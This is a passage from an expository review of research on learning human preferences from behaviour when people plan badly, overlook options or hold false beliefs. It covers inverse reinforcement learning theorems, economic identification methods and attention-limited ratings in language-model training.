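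Steinhardt and Evans accept that it is reasonable to expect the details of the student's work to reveal that she was working towards something, but they point to the history of language modelling. Linguists had good grounds for thinking that sentences are built like trees, yet models that treated a sentence as a chain of words predicted the next word better. The available data make the problem worse. Internet companies mostly hold short snapshots of many people, and even a long record of one student's browsing will include her course reading but probably not the exam she was preparing for.

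Accurate prediction in new situations would not be enough either. The essay describes a smoker, Bob, who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed. A learner that models Bob as valuing smoking will predict his behaviour correctly in a wide range of situations, but an assistant acting on that model might offer him cigarettes at random moments, which few people would want.

### Worse than learning nothing

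These examples show that the errors are possible, but not how large they are. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured them for a range of biases. They started from the *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of being in a situation s for someone who plans perfectly:

V(s) = the maximum, over all actions, of the average of [r + γ × V(s′)]

Here r is the reward for the next step and s′ is the situation that step leads to. The average weights each possible result of the action by its probability. The *discount factor* γ sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later, and is close to 1 for a patient person. Applying the equation repeatedly, starting from a rough guess at V, gives the correct values.

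Each part of the equation can go wrong in a different way, so Chan and colleagues changed one part at a time.

| Part of the equation | Change | Person it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Replace it with the Boltzmann rule | Chooses noisily |
| Probabilities | Exaggerate the likeliest results, or the best ones | Overestimates her control, or is an optimist |
| Reward r | Compress large gains and losses, and give losses a different weight | Is insensitive to scale and may fear losses |
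| Sum of r and future value | Count mainly the larger of the two | Cares about the best moment, not the total |
| Discounting | Lower γ, look only a few steps ahead, or discount hyperbolically | Is short-sighted |

The list includes limited planning but not rational inattention or infrequent updating, although a person with old information would also have the wrong probabilities in mind.

The experiment used 20 random decision problems, each with ten situations and two actions. Leaving any of three particular situations earned a reward, and each of these three rewards could take four values, so there were 4³ = 64 possible reward functions. A simulated person acted for 3, 15 or 30 steps, and the learner used Bayes' rule to calculate the exact probability of each reward function. Because the calculation was exact, any failure came from the human model or the behaviour itself, not from approximation.

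Chan and colleagues scored the learner by *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function. Lower scores are better, and a learner with no data that gives all 64 reward functions equal probability scores 4.16.

When the learner treated a biased person as noisily rational (the Boltzmann model), it often scored much worse than with the correct model, and could score worse than if it had ignored her behaviour. Using the wrong model did far more damage than the biases did. In one small grid, a person who could look only a few steps ahead went to a nearby reward because she couldn't see a larger one further off. A Boltzmann learner concluded that the distant reward was not much better than the nearby one.

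A learner can score worse than one that knows nothing and still often guess correctly, because log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a learner gives the true reward function a probability of 90% half the time and 0.01% the other half. Its average log loss is 4.66, which is worse than the 4.16 for knowing nothing, yet its best guess is right half the time, compared with once in 64 for a random guess. The result is therefore strong evidence that a Boltzmann learner is overconfident, but not that its best guess is usually worse than a random one.

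The same experiments suggest that modelling a person's bias can help even when the model is inexact. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy (Boltzmann) rationality. A learner also beat the Boltzmann one when it confused two types of short-sightedness, assuming a low discount factor when the person looked a fixed number of steps ahead, or the other way round.

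### Why a short-sighted driver can reveal more

Contrary to their expectations, Chan and colleagues found that a learner can infer rewards better from a biased planner than from a perfectly rational one, provided it knows the bias. This was true for at least one strength of every type of bias except the distorted view of gains and losses.

In a simulated driving task, a driver wants to merge into a lane with other cars in it, and the learner has to infer which of four reward functions she has. The functions differ in how much she cares about speed. If she plans seven steps ahead, she merges between two cars whatever her reward function. If she plans three or five steps ahead, she merges unless she cares enough about speed. In that case she leaves the road to overtake the car in front, because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see that this is a bad idea.

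| Steps the driver plans ahead | Information the learner gains | Similarity of inferred and true rewards | Score when a car acts on the inferred rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Information is measured in nats, as it is for rational inattention. Answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely takes about 0.69 nats. Watching the three-step driver therefore gives about as much information about what she wants as the answer to one such question, while watching the seven-step driver gives almost none. The last two columns come from a second inference method, and the similarity is 1 when the inferred and true rewards point in the same direction.

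Random noise in a person's choices can be informative in the same way. A perfect maximiser always takes the better of two options, however small the gap between them. A Boltzmann-rational person takes the better option more often when the gap is larger, so a learner can also infer the size of the gap from how often they choose it.

The last column of the table suggests that a poor estimate of someone's rewards can be fairly harmless in the task it was learned from. With seven-step drivers, the inferred rewards were far from the true ones, yet a car that acted on them still scored 0.856. The seven-step driver behaves the same way under all four reward functions, so mistaking one for another has little effect until the traffic changes.

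Chan and colleagues suggest that people could be trained to act short-sightedly when demonstrating tasks to robots. That would be hard to do with much confidence, since they also acknowledge that benefiting from a bias requires a precise model of it. All their results come from simulated people because, as they reasonably point out, nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so an experimenter could not check the learner's answer. But each simulated person had a single bias that fitted into one equation, whereas real people have several at once.

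### Can a tiny mistake in the model cause a huge one in the reward?

If every model of human behaviour is somewhat wrong, it matters whether a more accurate one reliably gives better estimates of what people want. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved two theorems about this, one discouraging and one encouraging, in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

They measured the error in a human model by its *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the person's real behaviour. This is the logarithm of the ratio of an action's true probability to the model's probability, averaged over the actions the person takes. If someone picks A over B 62% of the time and the model predicts 50%, the error is about 0.03. They measured the error in the inferred reward function by the squared distance between its parameters and the true ones.

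The discouraging theorem applies to actions that vary continuously, such as turning a steering wheel. In this setting, a learner can get a person's reward function badly wrong even when its model of their behaviour is almost exact. For any human model, any set of recorded actions and any margin, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by less than that margin in every situation, and for whom the recorded actions were the most likely ones. The squared error in the reward function inferred for that person is more than half the largest possible distance between two candidate reward functions.

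The proof works by adding narrow spikes of probability. Suppose the record shows a driver turning the wheel by exactly 12.3, 4.1 and 7.8 degrees. The invented driver behaves almost exactly as the learner's model predicts, except that she is especially likely to choose those exact angles if she has one particular reward function. The spikes are so narrow that they hardly affect the model's average error. But the learner's data consist only of those angles, so a learner whose model included the spikes would infer a very different reward function from one whose model didn't.

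The encouraging theorem says that under a certain condition

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model

The condition is *strong log-concavity*, which means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against a reward parameter, bends downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. If the curve bends only slightly, many rewards fit the action almost equally well, and a small error in the model can move the best-fitting reward a long way. With a model error of 0.03, the squared reward error is at most 0.12 if c is 0.5, and at most 1.2 if c is 0.05.

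The two theorems are compatible because the spikes break the condition. The discouraging theorem also concerns a single set of data and a person designed around it, while the encouraging one averages over all the data a person might produce.

How reassuring this is depends on whether real people meet the condition. Hong and colleagues give an intuitive example: if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never lead her to choose vanilla. They admit that the condition fails even in some simple navigation problems.

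Limited attention can also void the theorem's guarantee. At an attention cost of 4, the phone customer who expects only one new plan in five to be better reads the terms only if a better plan would be worth at least about 5.5 more to her. Below that point, the curve is flat, so the positive c that the theorem needs does not exist.

Hong and colleagues also applied the theorem to two specific biases. If a person's discount factor differs from the one the learner assumes, the upper limit on the model error grows in proportion to the difference. The same holds for false beliefs about what actions will do. But these upper limits can be extremely loose. With five actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95, the formula allows a model error of up to 800, compared with 0.03 in the example of the person choosing between A and B.

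In their experiments, the errors grew much more gradually. Simulated people crossed three small grids with a prize of unknown value, a smaller prize on the way, and lava to avoid. Some underestimated the 30% chance of slipping in the wrong direction, and others were short-sighted. Other simulated people tried to land a spacecraft on a pad whose position the learner had to infer. Some misjudged how strongly the engines would push, and others had not finished learning to fly. In every case, when the human model was slightly wrong, the inferred reward was also only slightly wrong.

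The researchers then recorded ten real people playing the landing game. They tended not to allow for gravity, so they often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The learner's estimate of the pad's position steadily improved as its model of the human changed from a near-perfect pilot into an accurate copy of these players.

This is useful evidence that the spikes in error allowed by the discouraging theorem are rare in practice, but the test was fairly easy. The "real" behaviour came from a network trained to imitate the ten players together. The improving models were mixtures of the near-perfect pilot and that network, so each one moved directly towards the "real" behaviour. In practice, though, an engineer who improves a human model may fix one mistake and introduce another. The learner also had to infer only one number, which the researchers knew.

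A later theoretical result is less reassuring about people who are still learning a task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers someone whose choices become, on average, as good as the best fixed way of acting. Without further assumptions about how she learns, an observer can in general infer only which action she prefers in each situation, not how much she prefers it. The paper obtains stronger guarantees by assuming she is Boltzmann-rational, and leaves learners with bounded rationality to future work.

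### Which mistakes do standard methods tolerate?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked exactly which differences between a person and a learner's human model could make the learner infer the wrong reward function, even with unlimited data. The looser of their two standards requires the inferred reward function to favour the same best behaviour as the true one, while the stricter requires it to rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order.

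A learner that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no error under either standard. One that assumes the Boltzmann rule meets the looser standard for anyone who, in every situation, takes the best action more often than any other and sometimes takes each of the others. It meets the stricter standard only if the person follows the Boltzmann rule herself. The learner can have the wrong β, but the person's β must be the same in every situation, which rules out the person who skims contracts and chooses ice cream with care.

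This explains why the Boltzmann rule often works and why it fails for people with these limits. For example, the woman who has never heard of the fast road never takes the best action.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about what actions lead to. Skalse and Abate (2022) guessed that small mistakes of this kind would lead to similar behaviour, but in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that there is no such guarantee. Their measure of the distance between two reward functions is 0 when the functions rank all behaviour identically, 1 when they rank it in opposite orders and about 0.5 when they are unrelated. If the learner's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the distance between the inferred and true rewards can be 0.5 or more.

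The proof uses pairs of reward functions that produce the same behaviour at one discount factor but not at another. Suppose a traveller can go straight to her destination or stop at a town on the way. Add 990 to the reward for reaching the town and subtract 1,000 from the reward for the step after it. If her discount factor is 0.99, the loss counts for 990 when she sets out, which cancels the gain, so the change doesn't affect her behaviour. At 0.98, the loss counts for only 980, so stopping at the town is worth 10 more than before. Scaling up both changes can make this difference as large as one likes.

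False beliefs cause the same problem. If someone thinks an action is equally likely to bring +100 or −100, she treats it the same as an action that always brings 0. But if the true chance of +100 is 60%, the action is worth 20 on average.

A learner that leaves out human limits misjudges people's discount factors and their beliefs about the world. People who plan only a few steps ahead behave somewhat as if their discount factor were lower than it is. People who have overlooked something, or are relying on old information, act on beliefs that differ from the learner's.

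This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' finding that the error in the reward shrinks along with the error in the discount factor, because they assumed that the data point to a single reward function. The traveller behaves identically under both of her reward functions, so her behaviour cannot distinguish them, the curve is flat between them and c is zero. Skalse and Abate also criticise the squared distance that Hong and colleagues used. Multiplying a reward function by 100 moves it a long way by this measure without changing how it ranks anything, while two functions with tiny values can be very close together and still rank everything in opposite orders. These criticisms are fair, and they mean that a small error by this measure does not guarantee that acting on the inferred reward is safe.

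However, Skalse and Abate's results describe the worst case. One unusual pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee, and few travellers have rewards of 990 and −1,000 that almost cancel. They accept that a learner might avoid the problem by considering only plausible reward functions, provided that the true one is among them. Their theorems are therefore a good reason to check an inferred reward function before trusting it, but they don't show how often a real learner would fail.

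*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms that a wrong β only rescales the reward. It also proves that when a person is slightly mistaken about her task, the reward learned from her carries over to new environments about as well as her own behaviour does, provided that some reward function close to the true one explains what she does in every environment considered. Human limits will often break that condition. For example, Banerjee and colleagues found that adding a liking for ice to the reward could not reproduce the driving of someone who overlooked ice.

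### The case for leaving the limits out

A simple model has fewer things to estimate. A Boltzmann learner estimates the rewards and perhaps one β. A learner that also allows for 20 possible planning budgets has to estimate 19 more numbers from the same choices, and these may not improve its predictions. In Jacob and colleagues' language game, a model with separate budgets for each level of difficulty predicted slightly worse than a Boltzmann version.

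A learner that models these limits can also err. Suppose someone goes to the donut shop twice because she likes donuts, and once takes the long way to the vegetarian café because it is sunny. Evans and colleagues' learner, which allows for temptation, might conclude that she prefers the café but is too weak to resist donuts. A simpler learner would count her visits and correctly conclude that she prefers donuts. An assistant that wrongly attributes a weakness to someone can overrule what she wants, which may be worse than missing a weakness she has.

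These are good reasons to keep a human model small and to be cautious about acting on it, but weaker reasons to assume noisy rationality, which is itself a specific claim about how people err. The results of Chan and colleagues suggest that including a limit roughly is often better than leaving it out, but only if the designer has picked the right kind of limit.

There is also a middle course, in which the learner keeps the Boltzmann rule but gives less weight to choices that look unreliable. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* does this by having a language model estimate the probability that a rater's pick reflects a cognitive bias. The method then sets β for that pick with the formula

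β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − probability of bias)))

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. If k is 10 and θ is 0.5, a pick with a 20% chance of bias gets a β of 0.95, and one with an 80% chance gets 0.05. Three biased picks would then count for much less than one sound pick. The estimate depends on the answer the rater chose as well as on the question, so a rater who avoids a well-known trap still counts in full.

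The researchers tested this on two collections of questions designed to provoke biases such as anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy. By default, three-quarters of the preference labels favoured the biased answer. Language models trained with the adjusted β chose biased answers significantly less often than those trained without it, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. The bias detector did not have to be very accurate. It sometimes got the direction of the bias wrong for a whole type of bias, which the researchers corrected using 20 labelled examples of each type.

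This improvement is easy to make, but the biased labels were simulated, and most of the questions had a better answer that a language model could identify. A rater who had not read to the end would be harder to spot.

The best recent evidence from real people concerns limited planning. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied 52 people steering a pedestrian across a simulated road and 47 overtaking cars on a simulated highway. They compared their method with the standard one, which assumes that people plan indefinitely far ahead. Their method trains several planners that share one reward function. Each planner adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a rough estimate for everything beyond them. Another network weights the planners according to the situation, so the model can represent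 a person who looks further ahead on an empty road than in heavy traffic.

On maps and traffic scenarios the learner had not seen, the new method predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions, compared with 54.9% for the standard method. For the drivers, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%. The inferred planning depths were also related to people's reports of their own anxiety and impulsiveness, which suggests the depths measure something real about the person.

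But the reward function was consistent with the one the standard method had learned. In these two tasks, leaving out the limit made the learner noticeably worse at predicting what people would do, but seems to have had much less effect on what it inferred they wanted. This error is milder than the simulations of Chan and colleagues would suggest. One possible reason is that the goal of crossing a road safely shows in almost everything a person does, however short-sighted they are. Another is that both methods were wrong in the same way. Kim and colleagues could check their predictions against what people did next, but had no independent record of what those people wanted.

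## Can behaviour alone separate what people want from what limits them?

No amount of data about people's behaviour can reveal what they want unless the learner starts with assumptions about how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

They describe a person as a reward function combined with a *planner*, which turns the rewards into a *policy*, a list of what the person would do in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, biases and limits, so a learner's human model is its guess at the planner.

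The example of the woman on the slow road shows how different pairs of planner and reward function can produce the same policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use pairs like the first three in the table in their argument, and the fourth pair describes a driver with limited knowledge.

| Planner | Reward for slow road | Reward for fast road | Road taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the road with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Slow |
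| Takes the road with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Slow |
| Takes the slow road out of habit, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Slow |
| Takes the best road she knows of, and does not know the fast one | 0 | 1 | Slow |

An assistant that assumed the first row was true would leave her alone, while one that assumed the second or fourth was true would send her down the fast road.

Behaviour alone does not rule out any reward function, because for each one there is some planner that turns it into the observed policy. One such planner ignores the rewards and always produces that policy.

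The mistake can also be serious. An assistant's *regret* is how much less reward it earns for the person than the best policy would have earned. Whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half the largest regret possible under some reward function. Suppose that, under the reward function with the widest gap between the best and worst policies, those policies score 10 and 0. An assistant that scores 7 has a regret of 3. If the true rewards are the opposite, the best policy scores 0 and the assistant scores −7, so its regret is 7. The two regrets always add to 10, so one of them must be at least 5.

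More observations would not help, because the proof already assumes that the learner knows the person's entire policy. New environments would not help either, because someone who minimises −R does exactly what someone who maximises R does in every environment. If the city closes the slow road or puts a toll on it, both will react in the same way. Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are easier to resolve. If two reward functions make the same behaviour optimal in one environment, the learner can tell them apart by watching an optimal person in enough other environments.

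Bayes' rule leads to the same difficulty. To calculate P(behaviour | reward), the learner has to average over possible planners, weighting each by a prior probability that it cannot get from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists face a similar problem when they generalise, because infinitely many theories fit any set of measurements. They usually prefer the simplest theory, a rule known as Occam's razor. The idea that a driver always does what she likes least seems like the kind of contrived explanation this rule should eliminate.

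Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Their argument has four steps:

1. No pair of planner and reward function can be much simpler than the policy it produces. Given any such pair, a program needs only a short extra instruction to run the planner on the rewards and print the policy.
2. The maximiser, the minimiser and the creature of habit are all nearly that simple. For the creature of habit, a programmer takes the program for the policy and adds "ignore the rewards". For the maximiser, the programmer adds "score 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else" and "take the action with the highest score".
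3. Reversing both the planner and the rewards takes little more than two minus signs. The true pair and its exact opposite are therefore about equally simple.
4. The true pair is considerably more complex than those in step 2, because it also specifies which actions are mistakes and how serious they are.

The first three steps depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the program for the true pair is "0", which would make that pair the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which basic operations such as reversing a reward function need only a short program. This is a mild assumption about the languages people actually use.

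The fourth step is a conjecture. The argument for it is that a full account of someone's biases would need a great deal of detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, between people in one culture, and within one person, so any particular judgement adds information that the policy does not contain.

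A learner biased towards simple explanations might halve an explanation's prior probability for each extra bit in the program that describes it. If the true pair took 100 bits more than the creature of habit, the creature of habit would have about 10³⁰ times the prior probability.

The fourth step is open to some doubt, because the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might itself represent goals and search for ways to reach them. Specifying the true pair would then take few extra bits. But this would only make the true pair about as simple as the others, since the first two steps show that no pair can be much simpler than those.

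Small differences could still matter, because under the halving rule an advantage of ten bits makes an explanation about 1,000 times more probable. However, the true explanation would not necessarily have that advantage. For example, "find the largest" and "find the smallest" are usually equally short commands.

Armstrong and Mindermann also considered whether other measures of simplicity would do better. One option is to count a program's running time as well as its length. The creature of habit does well on this measure too, because it never has to use the rewards. Another option is to require only the planner, or only the reward function, to be simple. That fails because the maximiser in step 2 has a very simple planner and the creature of habit has the simplest possible rewards.

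A learner can still predict behaviour, since every pair makes the same predictions. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, a 2024 paper, observes that a learner built only to imitate someone does not need to find their actual preferences, as long as the reward function helps it imitate that person. The ambiguity matters when a system tries to do better than the person it learned from.

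### Saying what counts as a mistake

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already explained why this case is so difficult. He imagined a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this the "easy" version of the problem because it removes every practical obstacle, yet he considered it far from solved.

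Even a perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a system to copy that person, mistakes included. To do better, the system also needs a model of human error that identifies which parts of the behaviour to discard. Christiano therefore says that this model "isn't an afterthought". Engineers usually train a model to make its predictions more accurate, but this cannot supply the model of error, because a record of what people did does not show which actions were mistakes.

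He also doubted that cognitive science would provide the answer. He thought a principled account of what the human brain optimises would most likely point to something like reproductive success, which is not what preference learning is meant to find.

Christiano's argument is harder to dismiss than the theorem because it does not depend on strange planners. Nobody seriously believes that the woman wants the worst possible drive, but sensible people may disagree about whether a smoker who keeps smoking is making a mistake.

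Christiano allowed an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave fairly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He did not expect the same approach to work for designing a city or running a company. Kim and colleagues' results for people crossing a road fit the exception for narrow tasks.

### Assumptions that people already share

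People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope a small set of them would let a learner infer the rest from data.

Many such assumptions are easy to state. For example, people rarely want to crash their cars, and they tend to choose better when a decision is simple and they have time to think. Someone who walks to a shop and finds it closed probably did not want it to be closed. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, another 2024 paper, notes that some attempts to model humans more accurately rely on researchers adding information about human behaviour by hand.

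To build an assumption like this into a learner, an engineer has to decide which part of a person's decision it describes. The word "bias" covers several quite different things:

- Short-sighted planning changes how someone works out the consequences of an action.
- Weakness of will changes how much weight she gives to rewards now and rewards later.
- Priming, if it works, changes which considerations come to mind.
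- A prejudice works much like a preference, but she may wish she did not have it.

Limited attention, infrequent updating and limited planning all affect what a person knows or works out, but not her rewards. A learner that allows only for limits of this kind excludes the driver who minimises her reward. It also cannot represent a prejudice that a person would like to be rid of, so it will record the prejudice as something she wants. Watching her more closely would not correct this, because an unwanted prejudice differs from something she wants in her attitude to the feeling.

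Knowing how someone reached a decision can sometimes help separate what they want from what limits them. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a poker player holds a full house, and her opponent can beat it only if he has the two remaining tens. She wants either to win his money or to flatter him by letting him win. She calls, which means she matches his bet and the players compare cards. If she wants money, she may have calculated from the cards that he is unlikely to have the tens. If she wants him to win, she may have concluded from his confident play that he has them.

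Her action is the same in both cases, but the calculation behind it differs. Someone who could read that calculation would see whether she used the odds or her opponent's manner, and whether she called because she expected to win or to lose. Reading it would be straightforward if she were a program with clearly named variables, but an observer of a human brain would first have to work out what each part of the activity represents. In practice, it would be easier to watch how she plays when she knows her opponent's cards, although interpreting that also requires normative assumptions.

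### Fixing one unknown to find another

Economists find the same ambiguity when they compare the number of unknowns with the amount of information in the data. In Rawat and Rust's account, the unknowns are a person's rewards, her discount factor and her beliefs about what each action leads to. With ten situations and two possible actions in each, they count 211 unknowns, 200 of them beliefs, while her behaviour provides only 10 independent numbers.

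They also show that the wrong rewards can easily explain behaviour perfectly. An analyst can set the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. If a driver takes the slow road on 90% of mornings, the slow road gets −0.11 and the fast road −2.30. With β = 1, the Boltzmann rule then reproduces her behaviour exactly. This method works for anyone, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the rewards are right. Such rewards can also give wrong predictions when the environment changes.

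Analysts often reduce the number of unknowns by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. They can then estimate those beliefs from data. Economists often also treat the discount factor as known and fix the reward for one action in each situation. A 2026 study of people reading serial fiction set the reward for quitting to zero. In the example with ten situations, these assumptions leave 10 unknown rewards and 10 numbers from which to calculate them.

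Rawat and Rust warn that fixing a reward in this way is "far from innocuous", since a model with the wrong value can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still make wrong predictions. For people with limited attention or old information, though, rational expectations is the more doubtful assumption, because it excludes cases like the woman who still believes the fast road is full of roadworks.

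If the rewards are known, an analyst can instead infer beliefs. In a 2025 study of professional tennis described by Rawat and Rust, Axel Anderson and colleagues assumed that a server wants to win the game, so winning has a reward of 1 and losing 0. With some further restrictions on what players could believe, they used the direction of serves to infer how players thought each direction affected their chances. They attributed the players' poor choices to distorted beliefs. This is convincing because a tennis player's goal is hardly in doubt, but few everyday decisions have such an obvious goal.

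Observing people in more than one environment can also help. According to Rawat and Rust, Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved that two environments are enough to identify rewards, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in each. Another result shows that observing experts with different planning horizons can reveal both rewards and discount factors. These methods assume that people pursue their rewards in a known way, so they cannot rule out the minimiser.

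Rawat and Rust report that economists have done relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who cannot find the best option. They also report relatively little work on telling whether someone settles for less because she cannot work out the best choice or because she has false beliefs.

### Changing the stakes but not the tastes

An analyst can sometimes identify inattention by making a choice matter more without changing what people like. Caplin and Dean did this in the laboratory by paying students more for correct answers, and the same method could work on the road.

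Two drivers take the slow road every day, one for the view and the other because she has never looked for an alternative. For a month, their employer pays them $20 a day to arrive ten minutes earlier. For that money, the first driver gives up the view and the second checks a map, so both switch to the fast road. When the payments stop, the first driver returns to the slow road, but the second stays on the fast road because she now knows about it.

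The drivers behave identically until the payments end, so an analyst who watched only the first two stages could not tell them apart. The conclusion also depends on their tastes staying the same. If the first driver had grown to enjoy getting to work early, she might have stayed on the fast road too, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that she had never known about it.

### Responses to different price changes

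Outside the laboratory, analysts can seldom arrange such payments, but they can often observe price changes. *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) showed how to use price changes to measure attention without knowing which options people considered.

In standard models of fully attentive customers, prices affect the choice between two plans only through the difference between them. Raising the price of a customer's current plan by $10 should therefore have the same effect as cutting the price of its only rival by $10. If many customers aren't comparing plans, few of them will notice the rival's price cut, but a price rise on their own plan may prompt some of them to compare.

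In this example, customers who do not look keep their current plan.

| Situation | Customers who look | Share of those who choose the rival | Share of all customers who choose the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prices | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Rival costs $10 less | 20% | 52% | 10.4% |
| Current plan costs $10 more | 22% | 52% | 11.44% |

The analyst sees only the last column. The rival gains 0.4 percentage points from its own price cut and 1.44 from the current plan's price rise, a difference of 1.04. Dividing this by the rival's original share of 10% gives 10.4%, which is close to the true increase in attention of one-tenth, from 20% to 22%. The match becomes exact as the price changes get smaller. In symbols,

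proportional rise in attention = (gain from current plan's price rise − gain from rival's price cut) / rival's original share

This formula gives how fast attention grows but not how many people were looking at other plans to begin with. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl find that number by assuming that everyone would look if their current plan became expensive enough, then working backwards. If attention follows a standard S-shaped curve, data at two prices of the current plan are enough.

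Heiss and colleagues separated attention from taste by assuming that some factors affect only one or the other. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl's method lets prices and other observed features affect both. They tested the assumptions in an earlier version of Heiss and colleagues' model against data and rejected them, but models that used those assumptions gave similar estimates of attention.

The method can miss some kinds of inattention. If people review their plans at random, as firms do in Mankiw and Reis's model, a price rise does not prompt anyone to look. Customers then respond equally to both price changes, just as they would with full attention. The method also assumes that an extra dollar matters equally whichever plan it is spent on, and that the unobserved causes of attention and taste are unrelated. Above all, it assumes that once people look, they choose according to a standard model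 of preferences, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested the method on 149 Yale students, who made 7,450 choices among ten goods from the university bookstore. Each screen showed only a random selection of the goods at random prices, and more expensive goods were more likely to appear. The students had a reason to choose carefully, because they received the item from one of their choices and kept what remained of $25.

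The researchers then tried to recover the students' preferences without using the record of what each screen had shown. The best available benchmark, which did use that record, estimated the effect of an extra dollar at −0.173 on the model's scale. A standard model that assumed students had considered all ten goods estimated only −0.054, because expensive goods appeared more often, which made students seem more tolerant of high prices. The method based on unequal responses estimated −0.157. It also estimated the effect of price on whether a good appeared at 0.133, fairly close to the true value of 0.15.

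This is better evidence than a pure simulation because the preferences belonged to real people, but the inattention was artificial. The researchers left some goods off the students' screens, and chose which ones using the same kind of formula as in their model. The experiment therefore does not show whether the formula describes how people overlook things in a shop.

They also studied about 79,000 people in Medicare Part D, 94% of whom kept their previous plan. Using a fuller version of the method, which allows people who do search to overlook some plans, they estimated that only 15% considered any plan other than their own. In a standard model, explaining why so few people moved required a switching cost of $1,224, but allowing for inattention reduced this to $287. It also changed people's estimated attitude to financial risk from liking to dislike.

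The difference would matter to a system that moved people to cheaper plans and let them opt out. In Abaluck and Adams-Prassl's simulations, the standard model predicts that everyone would go back to their old plan, while the model with inattention predicts that 96% of those moved would stay in the new one. Moving everyone who was not already in the cheapest plan would benefit each person by only $46 on average. Moving only people whose savings exceeded the estimated switching cost would benefit each of them by about $479. These figures assume that prices stay fixed, although insurers would probably change their prices in response.

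The table matches the main kinds of evidence to what they can reveal and the assumptions they need.

| Source of variation | What it can pin down | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Known stakes, such as winning a tennis game | What people believe or overlook | They want what the analyst thinks they want |
| Higher stakes for the same decision | Limits on the cost of attention | Tastes and the difficulty of finding out stay the same |
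| Changes in attention after a price rise | How many people look, and what those people value | People who look follow a standard model of choice |
| Repeated tasks in different environments | Rewards, up to a constant | Rewards stay the same, and the analyst knows people's beliefs and how they plan |

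## What does limited attention do to the ratings that train language models?

Price changes and higher stakes can show who was paying attention, but the data used to train a language model often consist of two answers and a record of which one a rater picked. The rater may have checked both carefully, or skimmed them and picked the one that sounded more confident. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) works out what a learner can and cannot infer from such records.

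In Xing's model, every comparison follows the formula

log-odds of picking A over B = default + β × (true value of A − true value of B)

An answer's true value is how good the rater would judge it after taking in everything relevant, so it expresses her *deliberative preference*. Here β reflects her attention and can change between comparisons. The default covers anything that sways her choice regardless of quality, such as the order of the answers or a familiar layout. With no default and a constant β, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

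The formula has the same form as the rule for the phone customer, whose expectations biased her choices and whose attention cost determined β. Xing uses rational inattention to motivate the formula but does not claim to derive it in general.

### Close or hidden

Suppose raters compare two summaries of a lease and split almost evenly. The summaries may be equally good, or one may leave out a clause that could cost the tenant a month's rent, and few raters read the lease closely enough to notice. If the true gap is 4 and β is 0.02, the log-odds of picking the better summary are 0.08, so 52% of raters pick it.

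Xing calls the first kind of comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". A Bradley–Terry learner infers a value gap of almost zero from both. Xing argues this is dangerous because the hidden kind includes comparisons involving fluent but misleading answers, or plans that look helpful but cause trouble later.

Standard theory makes the confusion worse by treating comparisons that split raters evenly as the most informative. In Xing's model, the information a single rating gives about the value gap shrinks with the square of β when β is small. At β = 0 with no default, the ratings are as unpredictable as coin flips and contain no information about value.

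### Every majority right, and the ranking wrong

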